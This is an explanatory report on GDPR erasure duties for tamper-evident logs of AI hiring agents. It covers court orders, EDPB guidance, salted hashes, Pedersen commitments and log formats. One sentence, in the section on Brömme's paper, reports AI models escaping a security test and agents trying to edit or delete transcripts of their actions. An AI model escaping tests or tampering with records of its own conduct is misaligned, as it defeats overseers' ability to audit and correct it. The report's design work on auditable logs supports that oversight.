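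On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models, but not those who had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, and at least one user asked to join the case to protect their privacy. Judge Wang denied the user's request, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

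The general duty lasted a little over four months. On 9 October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that released OpenAI from preserving new conversations from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers identified.

The dispute then turned to which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, because it considered more than 99.99 per cent of the sample irrelevant to the case. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample, and in December refused to reconsider. Judge Stein upheld that decision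 on 5 January 2026. Both judges thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the material protected users enough. The copyright suits were still pending in November 2026, Authors Alliance reported that month in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

The sample predated the preservation order, so the publishers did not receive the conversations that users had tried to delete in the summer of 2025. This weakens the case for having preserved everything, because the court suspended deletion for a vast number of people to secure evidence, and the parties then fought largely over data that OpenAI already had.

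Such an order creates a problem that a European company cannot solve with its own deletion schedule. An American court ruling does not create an obligation under EU or member state law, so it does not fit the exception in Article 17(3)(b). Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may exist. The vendor would have to rely on the exception for legal claims and argue that it needed these particular data. If the screening agent had sent the applicant's CV to the vendor's model, the company could erase its own copy on time and still have to tell the applicant that another copy was being kept for a lawsuit between a newspaper and a software company.

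## When regulators treat leftover hashes and ciphertext as erased

A company that deletes a CV from a tamper-evident log can leave the CV's hash in place so that the other records still pass verification. It can also leave an encrypted copy (ciphertext) that nobody can read because the company has destroyed the key. The GDPR doesn't list acceptable leftovers, but it covers information about any identifiable person, so the company has to work out whether anyone could still link the leftover to the applicant. If nobody could, the leftover is anonymous and the GDPR no longer applies to it. Several regulators accept that anonymising data satisfies an erasure request, but some lawyers think the data must be destroyed.

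### The EDPB's guidelines on blockchains

The most detailed official guidance is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, adopted in final form on 7 July 2026. A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers, called nodes, store and extend together under agreed rules. Deleting anything from it is difficult because every node has to change its copy, and some may not. Even so, under paragraph 50, a controller cannot cite technical impossibility to justify breaching the GDPR, and under paragraph 63, a controller who did not plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain.

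The Board then considers three ways to avoid writing readable personal data to the chain. One, discussed in paragraph 51, is encryption. The ciphertext still contains the entire CV, so deleting the key makes the CV unreadable only if the key hasn't already leaked, and only until somebody breaks the algorithm. The Board says that encrypted personal data are still personal data. It also warns that even perfect encryption will eventually become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely, and in paragraph 96 it tells controllers to allow for quantum computers that could break current ciphers.

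A hash does not contain the CV, but someone who already has a copy, or can guess its contents, could recognise the hash. In paragraph 52, the Board therefore asks for a salted hash, or a keyed one that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The company keeps the CV and the salt or key confidential and off the chain. While they exist, the hash is personal data. After the company deletes the salt or key, the hash "should not be linkable to the original data", provided that the algorithm is still secure and the salt or key was well chosen and never leaked. The Board considers unsalted, unkeyed hashes generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain.

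Paragraph 53 covers commitments, which are values that fix a piece of data without revealing it and that the company can later open to prove what the data was. A perfectly hiding commitment reveals nothing about the data, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the company has deleted both the CV and the witness (the secret needed to open the commitment), the Board calls what remains on the chain "useless", because nobody can recover the CV from it or even recognise it. The Board gives no warning about future computers for this method.

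An entry treated this way has "lost all its semantics" (paragraph 64), but auditors can still use it to verify the other entries, as they can use the leftover h2 in the job application.

In paragraph 103, the Board applies all this to the right to erasure and accepts that a controller may be unable to delete personal data from a blockchain when someone asks. The controller must therefore design the system so that it can make the data anonymous instead. This requires that the data on the chain not identify the person directly, and that the controller erase any other data that would identify the person indirectly by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board thinks this so difficult that it recommends other technology to anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity.

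### Conflicting advice on hashes

Paragraph 104 seems to take back part of what paragraph 52 allows. It describes erasure as technically demanding and often difficult when a blockchain contains personal data in clear, encrypted or hashed form, and advises controllers to store such data off the chain. Yet paragraph 54 recommends a keyed hash as one of the better things to put on a chain. A company that wrote a salted or keyed hash of the CV to the chain would therefore be following paragraphs 52 and 54 but going against the advice in paragraph 104.

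One way to reconcile paragraphs 54 and 104 is to read them as answering different questions. Paragraph 54 concerns cases where storing personal data on the chain is necessary, while paragraph 104 gives the default advice, which matches the Board's general view that personal data do not belong there. This is a better explanation than assuming that paragraph 104 means only plain hashes, which the Board does not say. Paragraph 104 doesn't mention commitments, so a perfectly hiding commitment is the only one of the three methods that the Board never advises against.

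When the EDPB consulted on its draft, some respondents asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB did not grant these requests and listed them in its consultation report among the misinterpretations of its text. It referred the respondents to a new footnote, which explains that identifiers and other metadata on a chain can be personal data but doesn't address whether a hash without its salt is anonymous. The EDPB did add a reference to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, but it kept its requirement that controllers combine such techniques with other measures.

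The Board's refusal is frustrating for engineers but defensible. Whether a salted hash in a company's log identifies someone depends on what else the company has kept, so no regulator could settle the question by approving an algorithm.

### A log that one company runs

An agent's log is usually not a blockchain in the Board's sense, because one company writes it and can change it without asking anyone. Paragraph 13 comes closest to covering such a log, as it deals with blockchains that a single entity generates and controls for itself. The Board says that part of the guidelines does not apply to these blockchains, but doesn't specify which part. The entity must still assess whether it needs such a structure for personal data, and the Board says the protective measures "could prove useful" for any blockchain that contains personal data.

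The company gains little from this partial exemption. It has even less basis than the users of a public blockchain for claiming that erasure is technically impossible, since it can delete the CV at any time and risks only a failed verification. It must also justify the hash chain, which should not be hard if it can explain who could otherwise alter the log undetected. It cannot use the log's lifetime as the retention period for everything in it. The Board rejects that reasoning for blockchains in paragraph 78, and the GDPR's limit on storage applies whatever the technology.

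A private log is easier to defend than a public blockchain in one respect, because the caution in paragraph 104 makes most sense where other people hold copies. If a regulator decides that the salted hash of a CV is still personal data, the company can remove the hash from its own log and explain the resulting gap to auditors, but it cannot remove one from a public blockchain.

Some time-stamping services anchor their customers' hashes in public blockchains such as Bitcoin's, and the exemption for single-entity chains would not cover those copies. Under paragraph 81, personal data should not go onto a chain that will outlast the need for them unless the controller can later prevent identification effectively. The company should therefore anchor one hash for each day's log rather than a separate hash for each applicant.

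### Identifiable by whom

Whether a leftover hash or ciphertext identifies the applicant can depend on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

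The General Court, the EU's lower court, partly annulled that decision. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, the court reasoned that the Supervisor should have judged identifiability from Deloitte's position, and that Deloitte had no realistic or lawful means of finding out who had written the comments. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside, but it kept the idea that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that pseudonymised data can be personal or not, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Legal writers call this the relative approach, as in Chiara's (2025) case note *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*.

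The agency still lost on its duty to inform people. A controller owes that duty to the person when it collects the data, so the Court judged it from the agency's position, and the agency knew who everyone was. The same reasoning probably applies to erasure. The applicant's claim is against the company, so the company cannot refuse to erase a hash merely because its auditor cannot tell whose it is.

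### Three tests for anonymity

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on the day the Board finished its blockchain guidelines, build on the judgment. The chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, but need not be zero. Someone's means of identifying a person do not count if using them would be impossible, take disproportionate time, money and labour, or break a law that people actually obey. A promise in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition. The Board also cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try.

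Data that meet all three of the draft's criteria can safely count as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The criteria apply to the leftover hash of the applicant's CV as follows.

*No record isolation* requires that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to a single individual. A salted hash is unique by design, so it fails this test if it still relates to the applicant at all. The company then has to examine whether anyone could use the hash to single out the applicant.

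*No linkage* concerns whether someone can match the data with other data about the same person. Deleting the salt prevents a match with another copy of the CV, but the hash's position in the log can still link it to the applicant. The hash comes second in its run, and if record 7 of that run still names the applicant, anyone who reads the log can see whose document the hash replaced.

*No inference* requires that nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and does not follow from general knowledge. The Board's example is working out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that someone called Alex belongs to a rowing club. An erased run could allow a similar inference. If only one person applied for a vacancy on 1 February, an empty run from that day suggests that they asked for erasure, which a recruiter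 might hold against them if they apply again.

### The company and the holder of the anchor

Suppose the French company in the earlier timeline deletes the CV in August 2028, after the six-month minimum, but keeps records 7 and 8 because it expects a discrimination claim. The table shows how the answer depends on what each party holds.

| Who holds a hash | What else they hold | Can they connect it with the applicant? |
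|---|---|---|
| The company in August 2028 | Records 7 and 8 of the same run | Yes, from the hash's position in the log |
| The company after it deletes the other records in 2033 | A forgotten copy of the CV, and the salt | Yes, by hashing the copy again |
| The company after it deletes the other records in 2033 | A forgotten copy of the CV, but no salt | Not from the hash itself |
| An independent auditor | One checkpoint for a whole day's log | Almost certainly not |
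| An independent auditor | A separate hash for each application, labelled with an applicant number | Yes, if it is reasonably likely to obtain the matching names |

The hash of the CV may therefore remain personal data until 2033, however long its salt was. The company may not have to delete it before then. It can argue that the exception for legal claims covers the hash too, because it needs the hash to prove that nobody has altered records 7 and 8. When the claim is no longer likely, the company has to delete the remaining records together with their salts and any other copies. The hashes can't become anonymous until it does. A forgotten copy of the CV would breach the applicant's rights whether or not the company could match it with a hash.

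Files outside the log need the same attention. Rejection e-mails, recruiters' calendars and the company's file on the erasure request may name the applicant and give the date of the run. If the file on the request also lists the log positions that the company erased, someone could use it to link the remaining hashes to the applicant.

An auditor who holds only a day's checkpoint is in a much better position. The checkpoint is a single value computed from thousands of records, and the auditor cannot use it unless the company supplies those records. Once the company has deleted the CV, it can no longer supply it. There is also a strong argument that the checkpoint did not relate to the applicant even before the deletion.

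Two parts of the draft could weaken this argument, especially if the auditor holds one hash per application. First, an entity that processes data on the controller's behalf has to adopt the controller's perspective, so if the auditor merely stores hashes on the company's instructions, they are personal data for the auditor whenever they are for the company. Second, the Board says that if a holder who cannot identify anyone is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to, the data become personal for that holder too. Auditors hold anchors so that they can produce them in a dispute, when a court or the applicant's lawyer may have the other documents.

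The draft does not settle the law. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the Board does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomed the Board's acceptance of a contextual test but found the framework too burdensome to make compliance simpler. A small employer would struggle to assess every auditor, hacker and former colleague who might recognise a hash.

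### Proposals to change the definition

The EU may also amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have added the relative approach to the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not have become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. That would have protected the auditor who holds one hash per application, but the company would still have had to treat the hashes as personal data as long as it could identify the applicant.

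The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the position keeps the existing definition and that talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that new wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable. An earlier Council of the EU paper proposed that the Board issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation. If that proposal survives the negotiations, the Board will have a large say in whether leftover hashes count as personal data. For now, the company has to apply the existing definition and the Court's reading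 of it.

### Whether erasure means destruction

Even if the leftover data really is anonymous, the applicant could complain that they asked for erasure and received anonymisation. The GDPR does not define erasure. In *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2019 study for the European Parliament, Michèle Finck observed that the word's ordinary meaning suggests destruction, but that courts and regulators had sometimes accepted less. In the 2014 Google Spain case, for example, the Court of Justice required a search engine to remove links from the results for a man's name, while the newspaper pages stayed online. Finck called for regulators to clarify what erasure requires.

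The Austrian data protection authority accepted anonymisation as a means of erasure in a decision of 5 December 2018. A person had asked an insurance company to erase their data, and the company had deleted some of it and anonymised the rest by replacing the identifying details with those of a fictitious customer. The authority's best argument is that Article 4(2) of the GDPR lists "erasure or destruction" as kinds of processing, which implies that they are different things. On this view, the controller may choose the method, as long as neither it nor anyone else can restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The authority added that an erasure does not fail merely because some future technology might make reconstruction possible. Germany's federal data protection commissioner also accepted anonymisation as a means of erasure in a 2020 position paper.

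CNIL, the French authority, was more cautious in its 2018 paper on blockchains. It considered commitments, keyed hashes and ciphertext, and concluded that deleting the secret makes the data practically inaccessible, which is close to the effect of erasure. It did not call this erasure in the strict sense, because the commitment, hash or ciphertext stays on the chain, and it left open whether the law should treat the two as equivalent. The argument for equivalence is that the right is meant to ensure nobody can learn anything from the applicant's CV again, and deleting the commitment's witness achieves that without damaging the evidence about other people.

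The British approach goes furthest. In 2014 guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office allowed an organisation that could not delete data to put them "beyond use". The organisation could not use the data for any decision about the person, and had to deny others access, keep the data secure and delete them when possible. This is practical for backup tapes, where deleting one person's file might destroy thousands of others, and it rests on the reasonable idea that harm comes from use. But the organisation can still read the data, so they are not anonymous, and the Office acknowledged that a court might order their disclosure. The arrangement also resembles restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR, but Article 17 covers erasure separately.

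Critics who equate erasure with destruction can cite Nowak, a 2017 case about examination scripts, in which the Court of Justice said that a candidate might ask to have their answers "erased, that is to say, destroyed". The Court made this remark in passing and about the law before the GDPR, but it is the closest the Court has come to a definition. The critics can also point to the GDPR's wording. Article 5(1)(e) limits only how long data may be kept in a form that identifies people, so anonymisation clearly satisfies it, whereas Article 17 requires erasure without any such qualification.

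Their strongest practical argument is that anonymous data, unlike destroyed data, can become personal again. The Board accepts in its draft that better technology or newly available information can cause this. By then the company may have closed, or may no longer know whose data it holds, and the applicant will not know that there is anything to ask for.

The Board has not fully resolved the dispute. In the blockchain guidelines, it accepts that a controller may answer a request under Article 17 by erasing the data or anonymising them. In the draft on anonymisation, it declines to interpret provisions that may require erasure of the original data. The first statement supports the Austrian view, but it concerns blockchains, where deletion may be impracticable. A court might expect more of a company that can delete records from its own log.

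The disagreement matters much more for ciphertext than for hashes. Once the company deletes the CV, its salt and every other copy, the only thing left to dispute is a 32-byte hash that nobody can interpret. If the company keeps an encrypted CV and destroys the key, the whole document survives and only the difficulty of decrypting it protects the applicant. The company would therefore be safer if it kept the CV outside the log from the start and put only a salted hash or a commitment in the chain.

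## Keeping personal data out of the log chain

To keep a CV out of the hash chain, the company first decides which fields it needs to answer each oversight question, then removes the rest or makes them less precise. It stores the remaining personal content in an ordinary database, where it can delete individual rows, and writes only a commitment to that content into the chain. When someone has a right to erasure, the company deletes both the content and the secret needed to open the commitment.

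### Deciding which fields to keep

According to *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a prompt to a language model goes to the model's provider, into the application's own logs, and often into a monitoring platform that stores prompts and answers for debugging. If the company leaves a field out of the prompt, it therefore doesn't have to delete that field from several places later.

It is easier to choose fields by starting from the questions an auditor or a court might ask. For the job application, the result could look like this:

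| Question | What the chain needs | What can stay out of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Which system assessed the application? | Model and software versions | Nothing |
| Is this the CV that the agent read? | A commitment to the CV | The text |
| Did the agent write only to the referee named in the CV? | "Yes" or "no" | The referee's address |
| Why did the agent reject the applicant? | A commitment to the reasons | The reasons |
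| Did a recruiter approve the decision, and after how long? | A token for the recruiter and a time band, such as "under ten seconds" | The recruiter's name and the exact times |

A token stands in for a name, and the company keeps the list that matches tokens to names elsewhere. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "yes" in the third row a comparison fact. The software compares two pieces of personal data while it still has them and records only the result.

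Xu and colleagues tested comparison facts on scripted workflows with invented customers. They introduced faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records, and had a diagnostic program try to repair them using different versions of the trace. With the full trace or with comparison facts, the final output was correct in all 210 faulty runs. With two common kinds of redaction, one deleting text that matches set patterns and the other deleting named fields, it was correct in 140.

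The redacted traces were also worse for privacy than the comparison facts. An attacker program decoded identifiers and compared them with a list of 32 customers. It identified the right customer in 225 of 240 runs after the first kind of redaction and in 221 after the second, because encoded e-mail addresses remained elsewhere in the trace. It identified nobody from the comparison facts.

However, a company that records only comparison facts has to predict what investigators will later need to know. A second diagnostic program, written independently, succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs with comparison facts and in all 42 with the full trace. In two of the three failures, the facts omitted a setting that the program needed.

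### Records 2 and 6 before and after

The table applies the design to the CV and to the referee's reply.

| | Record 2: the CV | Record 6: the referee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| In the chain before | The full text, including the referee's name and e-mail address | The opinion, and the referee's name, job title and telephone number |
| In the chain after | Record number, date, "CV received", one commitment to the applicant's part and one to the referee's details | Record number, date, "reply received", "sender matches record 5: yes", one commitment to the opinion and one to the referee's name and job title |
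| In the deletable store | Both parts, each with its own salt | Both parts, each with its own salt |
| Dropped | Nothing, since the rejection could rest on any part of the CV | The telephone number |
| Left after full erasure | The entry in the chain | The entry in the chain |

The mail gateway's copy of the reply still contains the telephone number, so its hash will not match the hash of the copy with the number removed. An auditor who wants to compare the two copies has to apply the same removal rule to both first.

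The software should write the content and its salt to the store before it adds the commitment to the chain. Valsorda explains why in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which describes a public directory of encryption keys built on a tamper-evident log. If the directory's operator loses an original after logging its hash, nobody can distinguish the loss from a refusal to show it. If the company's software added the commitment to a CV first and crashed before storing the CV, the company would face the same suspicion of withholding it.

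On erasure, the company has to delete both the content and its salt from the store and from every backup of it.

### Why a plain hash is not enough

Some designs still put an unsalted hash of the data in the chain, although an attacker can recover short values by hashing guesses until one matches. The Tom's Hardware article *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports a test in which a single Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card computed about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive data-centre chip, computed about 15 billion.

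At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker can try a list of a billion e-mail addresses in a tenth of a second. The gaming card would need less than half that time, and could try every ten-digit telephone number in 0.36 seconds. A longer hash hardly helps, because the same card computed ten billion SHA-512 hashes a second. Bcrypt, a function designed to be slow to protect passwords, cut the rate to about 305,000 a second, but trying the billion addresses would still take only 55 minutes.

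Short fields are the most exposed. If the chain contains a plain hash of the word "rejected", one guess reveals the outcome.

A salted hash prevents this:

c = H(s || m)

Here m is the data, s is a random salt and c is the value in the chain. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who doesn't know the salt would have to try them all for each guess at the data, which would take the gaming card roughly 4 × 10^20 years. If the salt leaks, searching the e-mail addresses again takes only a fraction of a second. A 256-bit salt is an easy precaution for logs that may last decades, because a large quantum computer could in theory search much faster than an ordinary one.

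The standard construction for a keyed hash is HMAC:

HMAC_K(m) = H((K ⊕ opad) || H((K ⊕ ipad) || m))

K is the key padded to a fixed length, opad and ipad are fixed constants, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Hashing twice stops an attacker who has the hash of one message from computing the hash of a longer one without the key.

Companies often use one HMAC key for many records, which is convenient for tokens because the same name always produces the same token. But a shared key is a poor choice for content that may have to be erased. Deleting the key would make every record that used it unverifiable, and keeping it would let the company recompute the hash of an erased e-mail address, so that hash would still be personal data under the regulators' test. The company can avoid this problem by giving each field its own random key, which then acts as a salt.

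Computing all the salts from one master key saves space but undoes the erasure, since anyone who holds the master key can recompute a deleted salt.

### Pedersen commitments

A commitment should be hiding and binding, two properties that *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) defines for a software-signing system. It is hiding if nobody can recover the data from it without the random secret, and binding if nobody can open it to different data. A salted hash has both properties against any realistic attacker. But an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every 128-bit salt and recognise the CV, or find a different document with the same hash.

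A Pedersen commitment hides the data even from that attacker:

C = g^m h^r

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the exponent from the result (the discrete logarithm problem). The number m represents the data. A CV is too long to use as an exponent, so m would be its hash. The number r is a fresh random number used as the salt.

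An example with small numbers shows why the hiding is perfect. Suppose g = 2 and h = 3, and every product is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 and 3 then repeat every 11 exponents, so m and r each have 11 possible values. If the real CV is m = 5 and the random number is r = 4, then 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592, which has remainder 16, so C = 16. A different CV with m = 7 also gives 16 if r = 1, because 2^7 × 3 = 384 has the same remainder. Each possible m has exactly one r that produces 16, so once the company has deleted both the CV and r, the 16 in the log fits every possible CV equally well.

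The same fact limits the commitment's value as evidence. The false opening exists, and only the difficulty of finding it stops the company from using it. In the toy group, h = g^8, because 2^8 = 256 leaves 3. Anyone who knows this exponent, x = 8, can open C to any m' they like by computing

r' = r + (m − m') / x

with arithmetic modulo 11. In a real group, no known method finds x in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A company that chose h itself might know x from the start, however, so g and h have to come from a public procedure that nobody can rig. Merrill and colleagues assume a single trusted setup, perhaps by a standards body.

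No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because perfect hiding requires every other document to have some r that would open the same commitment, and perfect binding rules this out. A designer therefore has to decide which property will depend on limits on computing power. Pedersen commitments hide the applicant's data unconditionally, but their value as evidence depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it with Shor's algorithm. The owner of such a machine could open an old commitment to a version of the CV with an invented qualification. The anchors would not expose the forgery, because they fix only C, which would be unchanged.

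This may be an acceptable trade-off for a recruitment log. In the French timeline, the company needs its evidence until about 2033, while the applicant's interest in privacy has no end date. If quantum computers arrive sooner than expected, the company can commit to its surviving records again with salted hashes and anchor those while the old commitments are still reliable. Even so, most companies would do better with a salted hash that uses a 256-bit salt, unless they want the proofs that Pedersen commitments allow. A salted hash is simpler, needs no special setup and faces no known quantum attack as damaging as Shor's algorithm.

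### One commitment for each field

Committing to each field separately lets the company erase or disclose part of a record. In record 6, the software would compute one commitment to the opinion and another to the referee's name and job title:

c_a = H(s_a || opinion)

c_b = H(s_b || name and job title)

The chain then covers a record that contains only c_a, c_b and the clear entries, such as the record number and the date. If a court wants the opinion, the company hands over the text and s_a. The court recomputes c_a, finds it in record 6 and checks the record against the anchored hash, without learning the referee's name from c_b. If the company has to erase the name, it deletes the name and s_b. The value c_b stays in the record, so h6 does not change and the court can still verify the opinion.

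Each field needs its own salt. If fields shared a salt, the court would receive it with the opinion and could test c_b against a list of names. Every record should also have the same fields, with a commitment even where a field is empty. Otherwise the presence of a "health information" field would reveal that the CV mentioned an illness. Each field adds only 32 bytes to the chain and, with a 256-bit salt, another 32 to the store.

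Separating the fields does not settle what the company should do if the referee and the applicant disagree about erasing the opinion. Software also cannot always separate one person's data from another's, since a CV may mention the referee in the middle of a paragraph about an old job.

### Three designs for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless somebody updates it. The draft forbids raw inputs, outputs, tool-call parameters and agent reasoning in the log and replaces them with SHA-256 hashes. Anyone who needs the raw data has to keep it in a separate system.

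None of these hashes is salted. The format has an optional random value of at least 128 bits for detecting replayed records, but the content hashes do not include it. Including it would not help much, because it is stored in the record, where any reader can see it and nobody can delete it without changing the chain. In the job application, record 4 would contain an unsalted hash of a search for the applicant's name, so an attacker could recover the name by trying a list of names.

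Sharif writes that the fingerprint, a further hash of an action's full content, "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". The draft's examples show the risk of relying on that. In its sample log of a £500 payment, the hash of the payment tool's parameters begins d4735e3a, as does the hash of the single character "2". Another hash matches the word "test", and a third matches an empty input. These inputs are obviously placeholders, but anyone can recognise them from their hashes because the hashes are unsalted.

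The draft recommends replacing an erased record with a tombstone that keeps the record's fingerprint. It says this replacement removes all personal data, but elsewhere it tells controllers to look for records that contain personal data "even in hashed form". A later version could fix most of this problem by storing a salt for each hash in the separate system and deleting the salt with the content.

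Racioppi's Mandato comes closer to committing to each field. It logs the tool call but replaces sensitive argument values with hash commitments, so that the company can disclose a value later without keeping personal data in bulk in the log. For record 5, the log could show that the agent sent an e-mail while hiding the address. How well this works depends on the salt and on the rule for which values are sensitive, and the description specifies neither. Mandato also logs the result of each rule it checked. If a rule allows e-mail to only one address, a record that the call passed this rule reveals the address to anyone who can read the rule.

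*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an architecture that keeps sensitive content in the company's own storage and anchors hashes of selected events in a blockchain. The paper responds to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and some agents tried to edit or delete transcripts of their actions. Its example uses SHA-512 without mentioning a salt, although the text allows other kinds of commitment. Brömme lists deletion required by regulators among the operational questions the architecture raises, but does not propose a procedure for it.

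Brömme suggests anchoring one Merkle root per batch of routine messages, but important events, including human approvals, may each get their own anchor. The recruiter's approval would then have a permanent public hash, and without a salt, someone who knew the format could try hashing the recruiters' names with possible times until one matched. A company that follows this design should salt every event and anchor approvals in batches too, perhaps at short intervals.

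### Personal data in free text

Personal data can enter the log despite Sharif's ban on raw inputs and outputs. Error records must include a human-readable message, and records of human overrides include a free-text reason. A recruiter could easily type "candidate was off sick" as the reason. Companies often rely on software to find and remove such details, but it misses many.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic documents in 25 languages. It measured recall, the share of the personal data items present that a detector finds. The figures below are for the most sensitive items, such as health data, criminal offences and dates of birth.

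| Detector | Recall on highly sensitive items |
|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source tool that relies partly on fixed patterns | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small multilingual model | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 |

Human checkers disagreed most about which items were highly sensitive, so these figures are approximate. Newer language models probably do better, but a company would need near-perfect recall to safely put the cleaned text in a permanent chain.

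In other tests, results depended heavily on the kind of data. On 1,773 hand-labelled documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that Presidio detected 97 per cent of those containing a US Social Security number and Microsoft's Azure service only 70 per cent. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive data in the study could not be detected by any of the four tools tested. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22.3 per cent of people's names in text unlike the main test set, while the older tool spaCy missed 4.9 per cent. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports the best recall among the systems it compared, but only 0.72 on legal text and 0.68 on medical text.

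Combining tools would find more, but agents also repeat identifiers in other fields. Xu and colleagues ran a small language model through similar tasks and deleted the fields known to contain customer details. The agent's explanations, tool arguments and tool responses still exposed the customer in 127 of 144 runs.

The company can avoid depending on detectors to keep personal data out of the chain by treating all free text as personal data. It would then put every message, reason and explanation in the deletable store and allow only fixed codes, numbers and commitments in the chain. It would still need detectors for the store, because if the referee asks for erasure, the company has to find every mention of them in other people's documents, and any mention the software misses will stay there.

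### Identifiers, times and sizes

A log chain without names can still link records to a person. If the company gives each applicant a permanent token, one leaked match between token and name exposes all of that person's applications. Using a new token for each run limits that exposure. Xu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could pair traces from the same customer and the same input data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When pseudonyms stayed the same throughout the study, the attacker scored 1 in all three workflows. With new pseudonyms for each run, the scores were 0.88, 0.50 and 0.96, so the change reduced the attacker to guessing in only one workflow.

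Exact times can also link log records to other records. Sharif recommends timestamps to the millisecond, which anyone with access to the company's mail server could match with an application's arrival time. The record number already gives the order of events, so the chain usually needs only the date. The exact time can go in the store as a separate field with its own commitment, in case someone later asks whether the recruiter really read the file.

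Even a count can identify someone. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how many rows of data each customer had. By matching that number with the row count in the trace, the attacker identified the right customer in 97 of 240 runs, and was equally successful with all 15 ways of preparing the trace. Removing seven counters from the version with comparison facts stopped the attack without preventing any repairs by the original diagnostic program. The customers were invented and the workflows were simple, so the rate does not apply to recruitment. But Sharif's format has optional fields for the size of a tool's response in bytes and the cost of an action, and either could reveal which of two CVs the agent had processed. The company should omit such fields or round them heavily.

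### PGP key servers and Rekor

Public systems that took in names and addresses have already run into these problems. People who use PGP to encrypt e-mail publish their keys on servers so that others can write to them. *SKS Key Servers Gone* (2021) points out that the keys usually include the owner's name and e-mail addresses. In 2018 The Register's *Things that make you go hmmm* reported the developer Michael Drahony's complaint that people could not have their data removed and that the servers passed it on to one another.

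The main directory of these servers closed in June 2021 because of "even more GDPR takedown requests", according to its final notice, which Fleisher (2021) copied to a mailing list in *shutdown of pgpkeys.co.uk and pgpkeys.uk*. The following year, Martin (2022) announced in *pgp.uni-mainz.de Takedown* that the University of Mainz had to shut its server because it had been asked to remove keys and could not do so across the network. Gallagher (2025), in *Design of a Modern Keyserver Network*, explains the directory's closure slightly differently, attributing it to the unclear legal position of someone who directs users to servers run by strangers.

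The key server network survived by replacing its old software, which could not handle deletion requests. *The State of the Keyservers in 2024*, from pgpkeys.eu, reports that all modern key servers can delete keys. Deleting a key was easier than deleting an entry from an agent's log would be, because it did not break a hash chain.

Rekor, a public log of software signatures run by the Sigstore project, does have that difficulty. Developers sign in with an e-mail account, and their address goes into a certificate that becomes public with the signature. Sigstore promises auditors in its documentation that entries are "never mutated or removed". Sigstore's post *Privacy in Sigstore* reports that a search of the log for one e-mail address found 112 entries. It also warns that someone may be happy to publish their name now and regret it a year later. According to Merrill and colleagues, privacy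 concerns helped to stall plans to adopt Sigstore for two large software collections, RubyGems and Crates.io.

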